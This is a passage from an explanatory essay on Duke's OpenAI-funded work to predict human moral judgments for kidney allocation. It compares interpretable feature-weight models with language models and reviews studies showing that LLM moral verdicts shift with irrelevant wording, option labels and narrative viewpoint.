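Fine-tuning helped a great deal, but the best language model still only matched the simple methods. With two options, the decision tree got about 12 more answers right out of 1,320. A language model's broad knowledge seems to add little when somebody has already reduced the patients to three features. None of the programs could do very well, because participants disagreed with each other and the question described only the patients, not the participant.

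The fine-tuned models also learned to flip coins, but usually not in the same cases as people. More than 60 percent of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models did not flip in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had. Showing a model a few examples of one person's choices did not enable it to predict that person's other choices.

The Duke program made a similar comparison in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). Keswani, Cousins and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on half of all their participants' kidney decisions. GPT-2 made more errors than two kinds of small neural network that learned from one participant at a time. However, the small networks had the advantage of learning from the person whose choices they would predict, so the result does not show that language models are worse at the task.

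### Does irrelevant wording change the verdict?

A language model processes the full text of a story, so details that should not matter may affect its answer. The way the story is told cannot affect a program that receives only a list of features.

Dickerson and colleagues checked for this by reordering the 14 questions, describing patient B before patient A, or asking each question without the earlier conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its preferred patient. GPT-4o changed its preference for one pair in each test. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so for five pairs when patient B was described first, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for six when the questions were reordered. Nearly all the changes involved patients with different numbers of dependents, the feature on which the models disagreed most.

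The survey of 28 pairs gave a more worrying result. Without the earlier conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. When a young heavy drinker competed with an old light drinker in the same health, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever was labelled "Patient A". In the original Duke survey, reversing the patients had little effect on people's answers.

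The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. They report that several models reversed their choices on the same two pairs both when the temperature fell from 1 to 0 and when it rose to 2. Swapping one pair's results with the other's at both 0 and 2 would remove this odd pattern for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and both DeepSeek models. A mix-up in the numbering seems more likely than a real effect, though this is an inference from the published figures.

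Other researchers have tested language models' moral judgments more broadly. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short stories and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but irrelevant to the moral question. A story might describe a picnic or a foul smell. The researchers placed these before dilemmas from three existing collections and measured how the probability of each answer changed. They tested GPT-4.1 and small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

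In dilemmas where both options broke a moral rule, the stories shifted the probability of an answer by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Some shifts were large even when the right answer was clear, as in a choice between helping and ignoring a hit-and-run victim. Unpleasant stories lowered the small Llama model's probability of making the moral choice by about 30 points.

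That figure compares an unpleasant story with no story. When the comparison was with a neutral story, no model's probability of making the moral choice fell by more than 9 points, so much of the 30-point drop probably came from adding text of any kind. The story's mood clearly mattered in another test, where models judged everyday acts by other people. The small Gemma model was 53 points more likely to call an act wrong after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. Stories also changed the verdicts on the longer Reddit posts, but not in a consistent direction across models. Images generally had weaker effects than stories.

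These changes in probability don't necessarily change a model's final answer, since an answer that falls from 95 to 65 percent is still the most likely one. Three of the four models that read the stories were also very small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters each, and larger models might be steadier.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and changed how the story was told while keeping the conflict the same. For 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, the verdict survived superficial changes but flipped when the point of view changed. The flips were concentrated in ambiguous cases.

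Some of those flips may be reasonable, because a person describing her own quarrel has a motive to leave out her worst behavior, and a sensible reader might trust her account less than an outsider's. But the model had no way to find out what she had left out, and someone who tells a story well could get a better verdict.

A good judge should also respond to changes that matter morally. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested changes that plausibly do, such as replacing unknown hostages with the reader's family, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or spelling out the good that breaking a rule would do. Most of these changes made the 22 models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the shifts were similar, at 8 to 12 points. But people responded most to family ties, while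 most models responded most to the benefits of breaking the rule. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily react to the changes as they did.

Like language models, people give inconsistent answers mainly in hard cases. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, participants changed their answer to a repeated kidney question 6 to 20 percent of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with those for language models, because Keswani and colleagues repeated the same facts on different days, while Shaw and colleagues added new text and measured probabilities.

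The causes probably differ as well. A person may get tired, lose interest or reconsider between sessions. If a model has not been updated and has no record of earlier conversations, its answers vary because of random sampling or differences in the input text.

Some of the variation is easier to remove from a model's answers than from a person's. Sauter and Schirmer asked each question 60 times, using three wordings and both orders of the options, and averaged the answers. This wouldn't work with a person, who would remember the earlier questions. But averaging helps only if the researcher knows which differences are irrelevant, and it cannot settle whether the model should believe the person telling the story.

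### What did OpenAI pay for?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has funded the Duke program. Duke University's grant record, *Making Moral AI*, lists OpenAI LP as the funder and July 1, 2022 to June 30, 2026 as the grant period, but gives no amount. Duke lists Sinnott-Armstrong as principal investigator, and eWeek names Schaich Borg as co-investigator.

The grant is usually described as $1 million over three years, ending in 2025. That description comes from TechCrunch's *OpenAI is funding research into ‘AI morality’*. TechCrunch reporters found an award to Duke researchers for "Research AI Morality" in a tax filing by OpenAI's nonprofit arm. A spokesperson said the award was part of the larger grant and pointed to a press release. The aim was to develop algorithms that predict people's moral judgments. Duke's later end date is unexplained in the record but may reflect an extension.

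At least two of the team's papers acknowledge financial support from OpenAI and describe their methods in detail, although Sinnott-Armstrong told TechCrunch that he "will not be able to talk" about the work. The two papers are *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, which presents the two-step model of individual people's kidney decisions, and *Moral Change or Noise?*. Neither names the grant, but their authors and subject are consistent with it.

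For that study, the researchers repeated the stability experiment on a larger scale. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions, in which they compared patients described by eight features. The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent rules both kept changing than for people whose answers and apparent rules both stayed steady. For the unsteady group, predictions also tended to get worse with time after the training session.

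Some of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using choices alone and also need people's reasons.

The published work that acknowledges OpenAI still mostly uses features and pairwise comparisons to study kidney allocation, with the GPT-2 test a small exception. The choice of methods was apparently deliberate, since Schaich Borg wrote in her slides that her team is "committed to using interpretable methods instead of black box models". The team's unpublished OpenAI-funded work may be different.

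### What a list of features still offers

The best argument for the team's choice is that no test can establish who ought to have received a kidney. If a program identifies tumors, doctors can compare its answers with later biopsies without knowing how it works. The Duke researchers argue that people have to examine how a kidney allocation program decides because they can't check its answers this way.

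A short list of features and weights shows that drinking counts and by how much. A language model can give reasons for its choice, but those reasons may not be what produced it. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) found that models can reach verdicts similar to people's while judging motives differently. They asked five models about a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models broadly agreed with people that reporting it showed better character. But people rated the doctor no more eager to help others when he reported the fraud than when he kept quiet, while the models rated him 0.65 to 3.52 points higher on a six-point scale.

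A list of features also makes it easy to exclude one. A program that never receives a patient's race cannot use it directly, although other features may still reveal it. A language model given a patient's full record might respond to her name, her neighborhood or the tone of a nurse's notes. Developers could delete such details first, but to do this thoroughly they would again have to list the features that may count.

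The Duke model also cannot make some of the mistakes that language models make. It scores patients only by the listed features, so neither the label "A" nor a story about a foul smell can change a patient's score.

The drawback of this steadiness is that the program ignores every important fact that is not on the list. Suppose a patient looks after a disabled neighbor who would otherwise have to move into a nursing home. A program that counts only dependent children gives her no credit for this, but a language model could take it into account even if nobody had foreseen the case. This limitation matters even more outside medicine, where moral problems vary much more and nobody has compiled a suitable list.

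In kidney exchange, the Duke algorithm also guarantees that moral scores never reduce the number of transplants. This guarantee comes from the optimizer, the program that searches for the best set of swaps, so it would still hold if a language model supplied the scores, but not if the model chose the swaps itself.

Even with the optimizer in place, a language model might also unfairly give different scores to two patients with the same age, health and habits because their doctors write differently. The Duke model would always give them the same score. Explicit weights also let a designer choose how to represent disagreement, as Freedman did in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, whereas the language models in Dickerson's study mostly gave one answer.

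### Has anyone joined the two?

*Morality is Contextual* combines parts of the two approaches by having a language model propose the features and a simpler program weigh them. Dickerson and colleagues trained language models on the Duke program's data, but their models produced choices directly, without a list of weights to inspect.

Sauter and Schirmer found another way to control a model. They identified a pattern in its internal calculations that corresponds to its sensitivity to context, and could raise or lower that sensitivity by adding or subtracting the pattern. This might help a legal assistant stick to the rules, but it does not show which facts the model takes into account.

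No published system appears to connect a language model to moral weights learned from people and then to a kidney-matching optimizer, but the parts exist. A language model could read a patient's file and fill in the approved features, a doctor could check them, a Duke-style model could calculate the score, and the optimizer could use the score to break ties. The language model could also flag facts that the approved features don't cover, such as the disabled neighbor, and a committee could decide whether to add them.

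This would work best for features such as age or years on the waiting list, where the doctor can compare the entry with the file. It would work less well for abstract features such as loyalty or fairness, because recording them requires a moral judgment that the wording of the file could influence. Developers could test for this by rewriting the same file in several ways and checking whether the entries change.
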